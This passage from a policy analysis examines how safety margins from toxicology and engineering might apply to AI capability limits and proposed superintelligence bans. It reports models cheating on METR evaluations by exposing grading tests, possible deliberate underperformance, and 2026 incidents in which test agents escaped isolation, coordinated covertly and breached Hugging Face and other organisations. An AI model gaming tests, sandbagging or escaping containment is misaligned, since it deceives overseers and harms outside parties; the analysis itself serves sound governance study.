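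Or the difference between the two models may be partly noise. Their 95% confidence intervals, 2.7 to 10.4 hours and 5.3 to 60.6 hours, overlap. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For the slightly earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. The top of that range was about twice the estimate, compared with five times for Opus 4.6.

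Harder tasks would help, and METR has added some. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who published METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, report that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

Tests can also come late. METR measures public models, sometimes well after their release, and skips some of them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up. A buffer has to cover the gap between tests of the most capable model that exists, and outsiders may not know about that model.

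### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts.

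| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR regards none of the estimates as robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals. That conclusion suggests the lower estimates are closer to the truth, but it rests on evidence from outside the test.

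Evaluators can at least see cheating, but a model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Anthropic's 2023 policy anticipated deliberate underperformance in more advanced models. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol do not show how much ability a model could hide this way, so they put no upper limit on this error.

### Forecasts that came in low

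A buffer has to allow for unexpected progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI checked the new figure by leaving out each model in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The check had shown that the estimate didn't depend on any single model already tested, but it couldn't show whether new models would follow the trend.

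An eight-month doubling time predicts 2.8-fold growth over a year, while a 4.7-month doubling time predicts 5.9-fold growth. A buffer sized in November would have been off by a factor of about two, even before the last two models came out.

Individual forecasters have made similar errors:

- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours between her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative.
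- The researchers who tested Astra without written reasoning had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached two to six times the first figure in 2026.
- The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to 2.

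Cotra's miss looks smaller in hindsight. If Faisal's report of a working week is right, the November figure was about 40 hours, at the top of her range. That figure also comes from a different set of tasks.

Some forecasts have instead been too high. Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's benchmark results, but the most aggressive of them have overestimated its practical work. A regulator would therefore need to know whether a threshold refers to benchmark results or practical work.

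Even an accurate trend would not show where along it a dangerous ability would appear. AISI cautions that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues more broadly that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, and that for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it too. He warns that a risk may already be too high by the time it is well characterised.

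### One illustrative factor

Suppose a regulator tests models every six months and wants a buffer, measured in time horizon, that covers three of these errors. The table gives a middle and a cautious value for each error.

| Error | Middle value | Cautious value | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the measurement | 1 | 5 | Opus 4.6, with an estimate of 12 hours and an upper limit of 60.6 |
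| Cheating | 2.5 | 6.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, at 71 hours if METR discards cheating and 11.3 if it counts as failure |
| Growth before the next test | 2.8 | 5.9 | A four-month doubling time, or progress 1.7 times as fast |

The middle value for cheating is a judgement, set halfway between 1 and 6.3 on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 1.7 comes from AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 months.

Multiplying the cautious values, as toxicologists multiply their factors of ten, gives a buffer of 5 × 6.3 × 5.9, or about 186. The lognormal method used for chemicals gives a smaller buffer of 7 × 7.4, or about 52. The 7 is the approximate product of the middle values. The 7.4 is the approximate combined spread if the errors are independent, where the individual spreads are the cautious values divided by the middle ones (5, 2.5 and 2.1).

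That result treats all three cautious values as the same percentile, although only the first comes from a statistical interval. Assuming that the errors are independent is a worse problem. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat. It also solves more of the hardest tasks, which makes the measurement noisier, and it helps its developer build the next model faster. All three errors therefore tend to grow together as models approach a dangerous level. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the factor rises from 52 to about 107. If the errors always move together, it returns to 186 and the percentile method gives no reduction. Three errors are too few, and the data on each too sparse, for anyone to estimate the correlation.

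Naam's figures could justify a smaller buffer. If benchmarks overstate practical ability 33-fold, that would cancel most of a factor of 52. This reduction may be reasonable for harms that depend on long, messy work, such as running a research programme. The case for it is weaker for cyberattacks on poorly defended networks, which are closer to what AISI tests.

At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 52 corresponds to about 23 months of progress and a factor of 186 to about 30. If the threshold were set at tasks that take one working month, or about 170 hours, a factor of 52 would limit models to a measured horizon of 3.3 hours, and a factor of 186 to 55 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed both limits in November 2025, with a horizon of 4.9 hours.

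## Which reasons for a margin still hold when the capability threshold is unknown?

The illustrative limits of 3.3 hours and 55 minutes depend on the assumption that danger begins with tasks that take one working month, but nobody knows where it begins. Some reasons for keeping a margin still hold without that knowledge, while others require knowing the point of failure, or at least having seen a few failures.

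### Five reasons for a margin

Engineers can allow for weak steel because a laboratory breaks many samples from the same mill. AI testers can also repeat their tests, and METR's confidence intervals describe how much a time horizon might vary. But all of that variation is in the score, and nobody has a set of dangerous thresholds from which to estimate how low the next one might be. Measured variability therefore justifies a margin for noise in the test, but it can't be used to estimate how far the score is from a dangerous threshold.

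Error in the predictive model is harder to allow for. Criticality specialists have a record of their programs' errors. Forecasts of AI test scores also have a track record, but it is poor, as AISI's revision of its doubling time showed. Predictions of what harm a given score implies have almost no track record. A new frontier model is also outside the tested range almost by definition. The NRC generally wants new experiments once an analysis goes more than 10% beyond the tested values, whereas METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.4 times its estimate for the model before it.

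A safety factor protects a bridge against an unknown failure mechanism only if that mechanism uses up the same strength as the known ones. A margin on capability may protect against more unknown mechanisms than a margin on strength, because most ways for an AI system to do great harm, including ways that nobody has listed, would require it to plan, write working code or keep going for a long time without help. A less capable system would be worse at nearly all of them. This is a good argument for a lower capability limit, although it doesn't establish how much lower. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on a single system being highly capable, such as those that arise when many ordinary agents act together.

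Plants that handle fissile material guard against human error by picking a particular mistake, such as putting two batches in one vessel, and setting the mass limit low enough to make it survivable. An obvious equivalent in AI is leaving a test environment connected to the internet. A regulator could permit only models that would do little damage if that happened, and could check this in a realistic simulation. Hansson recommends removing a hazard before trying to enclose it, and a capability limit removes some of the hazard that a sealed test environment only encloses. He also warns that drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later. Developers who trust a margin might likewise take less care over containment.

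The reason that holds up best is that a margin gives regulators time to respond. The three-second rule for following distance works because people know roughly how long drivers take to brake. Regulators similarly have rough figures for the speed of AI progress. If they need six months to act and the time horizon doubles every four months, they need a warning level about 2.8 times lower than the limit they intend to enforce. They can calculate this gap without knowing the danger point, because they choose both levels themselves. But if the limit is set above the danger point, even a prompt response when it is reached would come too late.

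### What the older fields take for granted

When toxicologists divide a no-effect level by ten, they assume that a smaller dose is never more likely to do harm than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell note that even this assumption is disputed, because a substance may cause a particular injury more often at a low dose than at a higher one.

The equivalent assumption for AI is that danger rises steadily with whatever the regulator measures. A time horizon describes how well a model does a task, usually alone, so it may miss what many copies do together. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models a July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face as a crowd crossing a threshold. In this mathematical model, agents look for the abilities an attack needs only when some agents are already attacking, so an ability they must discover for themselves can sustain an attack but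 cannot start one. The same agents would therefore be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, with the same test scores. These results come only from a mathematical model, which does not match the timing of the real attack. Its agents all see the same information, so they would join at the same moment, whereas the real ones joined over about twelve hours.

The older fields have also had failures they could survive and learn from. Clausen and Cantwell compare the history of safety factors to a blindfolded walker who looks for the top of a hill by feeling the slope and taking one step at a time. This method fails if the hill has a cliff. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies systems that can make irreparable errors but can always do nothing without penalty. Such a system can learn safely when situations are close to its past experience. Plaut proves that if every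 situation is far from past experience, the system has no safe way to explore and cannot be sure of eventually doing nearly as well as the best possible rule.

Developers can learn from AI's past survivable failures how agents escape from test environments. It is much less clear that they can also learn from those failures how to control a system more capable than its controllers. Drawing lessons about control from these escapes is the kind of extrapolation for which Plaut recommends inaction.

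In a rat study, toxicologists also count a definite harm, such as blindness. Regulators could define harm from cyberattacks almost as clearly, but definitions of superintelligence differ, and "loss of control" could mean anything from a runaway test to the end of human government. Regulators would also have to say how much risk they accept. Toxicologists aim for a dose "unlikely" to put people at appreciable risk, and Clausen and Cantwell ask whether that means a probability of one in two, one in a thousand or one in a million.

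Finally, steel breaks at the same force whether or not anyone is measuring it, but AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have begun with agents trying to find out how a test was scored.

Cyberattacks come closest to meeting all these conditions, because testers can define the harm and most failures are survivable. A takeover by superintelligence is furthest from meeting them, and it is the danger for which people most often propose a prohibition.

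### Anchoring the limit from below

The main objection to a capability buffer is that "ten times below the threshold" has no meaning if nobody knows the threshold. If a regulator wrote that limit into law, developers could not work out what the law permitted.

Toxicologists set exposure limits without knowing the true threshold, by dividing a no-effect level by a factor. A regulator could do the same for AI, starting from the most capable models that people have used widely without serious harm.

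If the starting point is 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR considers reliable with its current tasks, a tenfold cut gives a limit of 96 minutes. That is about the level of the best models released in spring 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and would exceed the limit. The reply does produce a definite limit, but that limit would prohibit models that hundreds of millions of people have used.

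The factor of ten is also hard to justify here. Unlike a toxicologist, the regulator doesn't have to extrapolate from animals to people, because any evidence that 16-hour models have been harmless already concerns people. The better comparison is with a study that ended too soon, because a frontier model is the newest for only a few months and some harms could take longer to appear. EPA's full factor for a short study is 10, and ECHA's default for a 90-day study is 2. With a factor of 2, the limit would be 8 hours.

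A limit anchored from below is also difficult to raise. Toxicologists can test whether a larger dose is harmless by giving it to more rats. Nobody can find out whether a 32-hour model is harmless in use without building one and using it, and there is no equivalent of an animal test to run first. Simulations and small trials would help, but they can miss harms that depend on wide use. The limit would therefore stay near the level of existing models unless someone took the risk it was meant to prevent.

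### The break-ins of 2026

Measuring down from today's models makes sense only if today's models are harmless. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on that.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR also investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

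Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, saying that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Whether these models' capability can still count as a no-effect level depends on which effect the regulator has in mind. If it is unauthorised entry into other people's computers, the models had that effect, so a toxicologist would call their capability a lowest-effect level and divide it by a further factor, up to 10 at EPA and 3 at ECHA. If the models had time horizons of about 16 hours, which is only a guess, dividing by 10 twice would give a limit of 9.6 minutes. If the effect is a catastrophe, none has happened, and 16 hours could stand as a provisional no-effect level.

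Both readings are defensible, but they give limits that differ by a factor of ten. Toxicologists reduce the problem by deciding which effect to look for before they see the results, because a regulator who chose the effect afterwards could get almost any limit.

The break-ins probably required both poor isolation and capable models, although a developer might blame only the isolation. Better isolation would have prevented them, but less capable agents in the same poorly isolated environment would probably not have got into Hugging Face. Isolation will also fail again from time to time, so a limit should not be based on a capability level that is harmless only when nobody makes a mistake.

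In June, the public record of Anthropic's models showed no such break-ins, although the faulty tests had started by April. A finding of no effect is only as reliable as the search for effects, and in AI the developer usually does that search.

### How much risk does one step carry?

A regulator can estimate the chance that the next increase in capability will cross the threshold, instead of fixing a distance below it. This requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes someone's beliefs before new evidence comes in.

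A simple choice is a log-uniform prior, under which every doubling within some range is equally likely to contain the threshold. Suppose the range runs from today's level to 1,000 times that level. The chance that a step crosses the threshold is then:

*risk = log(new level ÷ today's level) ÷ log(1,000)*

Doubling capability carries a risk of 0.301 ÷ 3, or about 10%. If the regulator will accept a risk of only 1%, capability may rise by a factor of at most 1,000 to the power 0.01, which is about 1.07, or an increase of about 7%.

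The table shows the results under other priors. Under the uniform prior, equal increases in capability are equally likely to contain the threshold, so it is as likely to lie between 500 and 501 times today's level as between 1 and 2 times.

| Prior for the threshold | Risk of doubling | Step with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, up to 10 times today's level | 30% | 2.3% |
| Log-uniform, up to 1,000 times | 10% | 7% |
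| Log-uniform, up to 1,000,000 times | 5% | 15% |
| Uniform, up to 1,000 times | 0.1% | To 11 times today's level |

The second and fourth rows use the same range and the same tolerance for risk, but one permits a 7% increase and the other an elevenfold increase. The uniform prior isn't neutral, because it implies a 90% chance that the threshold is more than 100 times today's level, which hardly anyone who supports a prohibition believes. A log-uniform prior is a more natural choice for a quantity that grows by doubling, but no data favour it, and its ceiling is arbitrary.

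For steps within the first thousandfold, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million has the same effect as keeping the lower ceiling and adding a 50% chance that there is no threshold in that range. People who disagree about the ceiling therefore partly disagree about whether the danger exists.

The width of the range also depends on the units. If a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a 2.8-fold increase in time horizon, a thousandfold range in horizon is roughly a 150,000-fold range in compute. A regulator who kept the number 1,000 when changing units would unknowingly change the prior.

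If frontier models' time horizons double every four months, a 7% step takes about 12 days and a 15% step about 24. Such limits could not be enforced with any current test, because the confidence interval for a frontier model's time horizon spans a factor of four or more.

A tolerance of 1% is not especially strict either. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If the regulator accepted only a 3 in 100,000 risk, as with the consistent mill's girders, the permitted step would be 0.02%, or less than an hour of progress at the present rate.

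People accept risks for the sake of benefits. If a doubling carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it is worth taking on average only if the gain from a safe doubling exceeds a ninth of the loss from a catastrophe. With a 5% risk, the gain has to exceed a nineteenth of the loss. When the loss is everything people have, either would be a large gain from one doubling, although someone with the uniform prior would need a gain of only about a thousandth of the loss.

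The model is therefore a poor way to find the right limit, but it is more useful for showing what a given limit assumes. For example, anyone who would allow a doubling and accepts no more than a 1% risk must believe that the threshold is probably very far away, or that there isn't one.

### The ladder in the dark

A thousandfold range contains about ten doublings, so the log-uniform prior describes a ladder with ten rungs, any of which might be the dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of a halt to AI development, use a similar picture in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company five times as much money as the last. Nobody knows which rung is the top, but if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everybody.

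If any of ten rungs is equally likely to be the fatal one, the first step has a 10% chance of killing the climbers. If they survive, the risk rises to 11% on the second step, 20% on the sixth and 50% on the ninth. A company that cared only about its own expected revenue would accept any risk below 80%, because a fivefold increase in revenue with a 20% chance of survival breaks even. It would therefore plan to stop after the ninth rung, with a 90% chance of reaching the fatal one by then.

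Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, also find that risk rises after each safe step. They treat every temperature already reached as safe, and assume the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest of these and a ceiling of 4.27°C of warming. Warming by another 0.1°C carries a 2.8% risk of crossing the threshold from a starting point of 0.73°C, but 6.5% from 2.73°C, because the same step covers a larger share of the remaining range.

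The result assumes that the ceiling is fixed. Someone who gave equal weight to the thousandfold and millionfold ceilings would start with a 7.5% risk for the first doubling. Each safe step would count as evidence for the higher ceiling. The risk would still rise, but only to about 12% for the sixth doubling, compared with 20% under the lower ceiling alone.

Critics of the book, including the philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, have objected that its argument relies too heavily on a sudden leap from AI that people can control to AI that they can't. If progress is gradual, less capable systems should show signs that control is weakening, and developers can learn from them. The break-ins of 2026 could be such signs. Scher and colleagues would answer that the hardest problems appear only in systems too powerful to correct, so the problems seen in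 weaker systems would not prepare developers for them.

The critics are right that the ladder analogy leaves out every source of information except survival. Developers can also examine a model's reasoning, run simulations and study small failures. How much this helps depends on whether those failures resemble the large one, and nobody has shown that they do. The analogy also doesn't support a margin of any particular size. If the ladder explodes as soon as the climbers reach a dangerous rung, then climbers who are still alive are on a safe rung and gain nothing by climbing down.

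### Harm that arrives late

The economics of tipping points supports that conclusion, provided that harm is immediate. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, extend a result that Tsur and Zemel first obtained in 1994. When crossing an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe at once, there is a range of levels at which the best policy is to stay put. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and going lower, for example by a tenfold cut from today's level, sacrifices benefits without making anyone safer.

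Liski and Salanié then suppose that the catastrophe comes after a random delay, and that nobody can tell whether it is already on its way. They compare the situation to that of a skater on thin ice, who may still get back to the shore after the first crack if the ice holds for long enough. In their model, the skater doesn't hear the crack. They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet:

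*legacy = triggered but not yet visible ÷ (triggered but not yet visible + never triggered)*

Applied to the log-uniform prior, the formula shows how little a quiet year can prove. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times in a year, which carries a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, and that harm takes two years on average to appear. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of the year, the chance that one is under way has fallen only to 25%. With an average delay of six months it would be 16%, and with one month 3.5%. In the two-year case, people would have to stop all progress for about seven more years before the figure fell to 1%. (These calculations use Liski and Salanié's assumption that the delay follows an exponential distribution, with the same chance of ending in any month.)

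A delay can therefore justify going below the present level. Whether it does depends on how far retreat would limit the damage. Liski and Salanié prove two contrasting results:

- If retreat would do little to limit the damage, the best policy never retreats, and a larger legacy makes the planner go further. The catastrophe is probably coming anyway, so the planner takes the benefits while they last.
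- If retreat would limit the damage a great deal, the planner who faces a large legacy cuts back sharply, waits, and later goes up again, perhaps beyond the starting point.

They apply the model to pandemics and climate change, and both cases are conceivable for AI. If the harm would come from models that developers still control, withdrawing those models would reduce it, and a temporary limit well below today's capability level could make sense. If it would come from models whose weights anyone can download, or from knowledge that developers can't unlearn, a limit on new models would do much less. The fatalistic result holds only where restraint would achieve little, so it isn't a reason for recklessness. But it does mean that anyone proposing a buffer below today's level must show that pulling back would reduce the harm, and the toxicological analogy doesn't show this.

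Simulations in Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014) show that an unknown threshold need not lead to a halt. The strongest tipping points they consider raise the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to $14 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and lower peak warming from 3.3°C to 2.8°C. The effect on the tax grows over time. Policymakers in these models continue to allow emissions because the world after a tipping point is worse but still governable, and they can respond with steeper emissions cuts. If nobody were left to respond, crossing the threshold would cause a far larger loss, and the case for stopping would be far stronger.

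### Limiting the pace

If no one can say how far below the threshold to stop, regulators could limit how fast developers approach it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm, such as an AI developer, that decides how quickly to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People learn about the technology by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

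They prove that what they call an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best result it can guarantee, whatever the firm knows. The regulator works out the path it would follow with only its own information, and forbids the firm to go faster. The limit changes as evidence arrives. If the firm goes slower than the limit, it does so because waiting might bring bad news, so society does no worse. The adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would always want to keep to later.

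This is the strongest formal support for basing a margin on time. The proof requires the regulator to measure the technology's level and to have a prior, but not to know the danger point. Under the log-uniform prior, if society accepted a 1% risk each year, capability could grow by 7% in the first year, whereas the time horizon now grows about eightfold a year. Because the theory treats scaling as irreversible, the cap can stay level but never fall, so the theory doesn't support a cut below the level already reached.

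Several countries would have to observe the same limit, which is harder when the threshold is unknown. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds that treaties can easily keep countries below a known threshold if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse.

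When the danger point is known, a country has every reason to stop short of it, because crossing it would bring disaster on that country as well as everyone else. The incentive to stop is weaker when the danger point is unknown. Under the log-uniform prior, each country can reason that going 7% beyond the agreed level would give it all of the advantage and add only a 1% risk of disaster, with most of the harm falling on others.

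Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction in laboratory games. In theory, cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than a certain width and fails when it is wider. The players' behaviour changed sharply around that width, as predicted. In experiments of this type, players with an uncertain threshold also pledged less than they had proposed, and then paid even less. These were small games about money, and governments that feared extinction might behave differently. But if the finding applies to them, research that narrowed the range of plausible AI thresholds could make an agreement easier to keep, even if it never located the threshold.

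## How could a buffer be written into a ban on superintelligence, and what would it cost?

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is one sentence long and sets no capability limit. Its prohibition would end only once most scientists agreed that the technology could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it.

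Both conditions concern when the ban would end, but they don't help decide which projects it would cover in the meantime. A company training a model somewhat better than today's could say it wasn't developing superintelligence, and nobody could show otherwise until the model existed.

The signatories differ over what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban. On Russell's reading, developers would have to prove that a system was safe, and regulators might not need the line that a ban requires.

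Public buy-in is also hard to measure. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently based this on the finding that only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. That finding is much weaker than his claim, since someone can want more regulation without opposing the race.

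### Proposals that draw a line

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) define superintelligence in their draft treaty as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who uses more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would only have to prove how much computation the developer used.

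The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single step of arithmetic. MIRI says in a post explaining its numbers that it would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late.

Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher limit in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares both proposals with two existing laws.

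| Training computation (FLOP) | What happens above this level |
|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI: American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| 10²³ | MIRI: no further training of models that predate the treaty |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI: no training of new models |
| 10²⁵ | EU: extra duties for developers. Aguirre: developers must report the total |
| 10²⁶ | California: the law counts the model as a "frontier model". Aguirre: developers can no longer avoid strict liability by pointing to low computation |
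| 10²⁷ | Aguirre: no training at all |

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models trained at that scale with current methods to be harmless, and because it leaves "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress". By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the threshold amount of computation. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft lets people keep using them and forbids only large amounts of further training.

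The draft compares its limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI draft would leave old models in use while limiting new ones to a level well below them.

Aguirre's proposed limit on training computation, 10²⁷ operations, was larger than any training run at the time. He calls computation a very imperfect proxy for capability and doesn't estimate how far his limit is from danger. He wants the limit as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and would deal with less extreme systems through liability and licensing. Companies publish so little about their largest models that outsiders may not know when one exceeds the limit.

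He also proposes limiting a running AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the compute used to train the large model would count towards the small model's total. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human set the threshold for relief from strict liability at no more than a tenth of the ban's limit, which gives developers a reason to stay well below that limit.

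*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, tries to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years by forbidding what might lead to it. starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticises the plan, lists its four conditions:

- No AI may improve other AI.
- No AI may be capable of breaking out of its environment.
- No AI may be unbounded.
- AI must not be generally intelligent enough to reach superhuman level at general tasks.

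A rule of this kind needs no estimate of how much computation is dangerous, although the plan also requires licences for models above a certain size. But developers may already be breaching two of the conditions, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of their test environment and AI companies use their models to help build the next ones.

### A fixed number is a shrinking buffer

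Unlike a bridge, a limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve elsewhere, because it ignores the improvements that effective compute takes into account. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and about 4 × 10²¹ after five to hold capability steady. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after it was drafted. By then, 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model as capable as one that needed 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of drafting, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1. The buffer below 2025 models would therefore be largely gone before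 the treaty took effect. MIRI also says that more recent data suggest a faster rate.

This is the main reason why the draft bans some AI research as well as large training runs. Inspectors would allow only listed methods in runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If someone nevertheless improved methods in secret at the old pace, an unmonitored run of 10²² could match a forbidden one after about four years. (The thousandfold gap between the two proposed bans is worth a little over six years of progress at the same rate.)

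Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. If the limit had been tightened because of a discovery that made training more efficient, a dispute between the two countries would restore the old, looser limit. A safer rule would keep the tighter limit until both countries agreed to relax it.

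Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better methods, or raise it if developers could offer something like a mathematical proof of safety. Neither proposal has an automatic schedule. A schedule could, for example, cut the limit to a third each year unless inspectors found that progress had stopped, but the limit would then fall to the level of ordinary computers within a couple of decades.

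### How much risk should the buffer leave?

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable because other industries guard against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is sound, although each industry measures something different.

| Industry | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation |
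| Airliners | Each kind of catastrophic system failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours |
| Refineries and similar plants, Britain | An accident that kills 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years |

The aviation figure shows how regulators can arrive at such a number. They started with accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed about a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed, rather than worked out from the records, that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided by 100.

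Work on AI is much less advanced. Few AI companies put a number on the risk they will tolerate, though their leaders do estimate the risk itself. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

Even if governments agreed on a tolerance, they couldn't calculate a limit from it without a probability distribution for the danger point. Suppose two experts both think the most likely danger point with present methods is 10²⁷ FLOP. Each describes their uncertainty with a normal distribution on a scale of powers of ten, but the first expert's standard deviation is one power of ten and the second's is two.

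| Accepted chance that danger begins below the limit | First expert's limit (FLOP) | Second expert's limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²² |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 in a billion | 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ |

A single H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations in about a second, so by the second expert's estimate, meeting the airliner standard would require banning nearly all computing. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a risk of about 1 in 740 according to the first expert and 1 in 15 according to the second. The log-uniform model in the previous section gave similarly unstable answers. The second expert's doubt is plausible, since one commenter on MIRI's post thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence.

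MIRI accepts that its number is a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake hard. That is a good argument for stopping, but it gives no reason to prefer 10²⁴ to 10²³ or 10²⁵. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further and concludes that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development altogether.

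### Would countries keep to it?

Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, mentioned in the previous section, measured how much uncertainty an agreement can withstand. The researchers recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into 50 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips in total, each member lost €15.

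Ten of the groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had paid.

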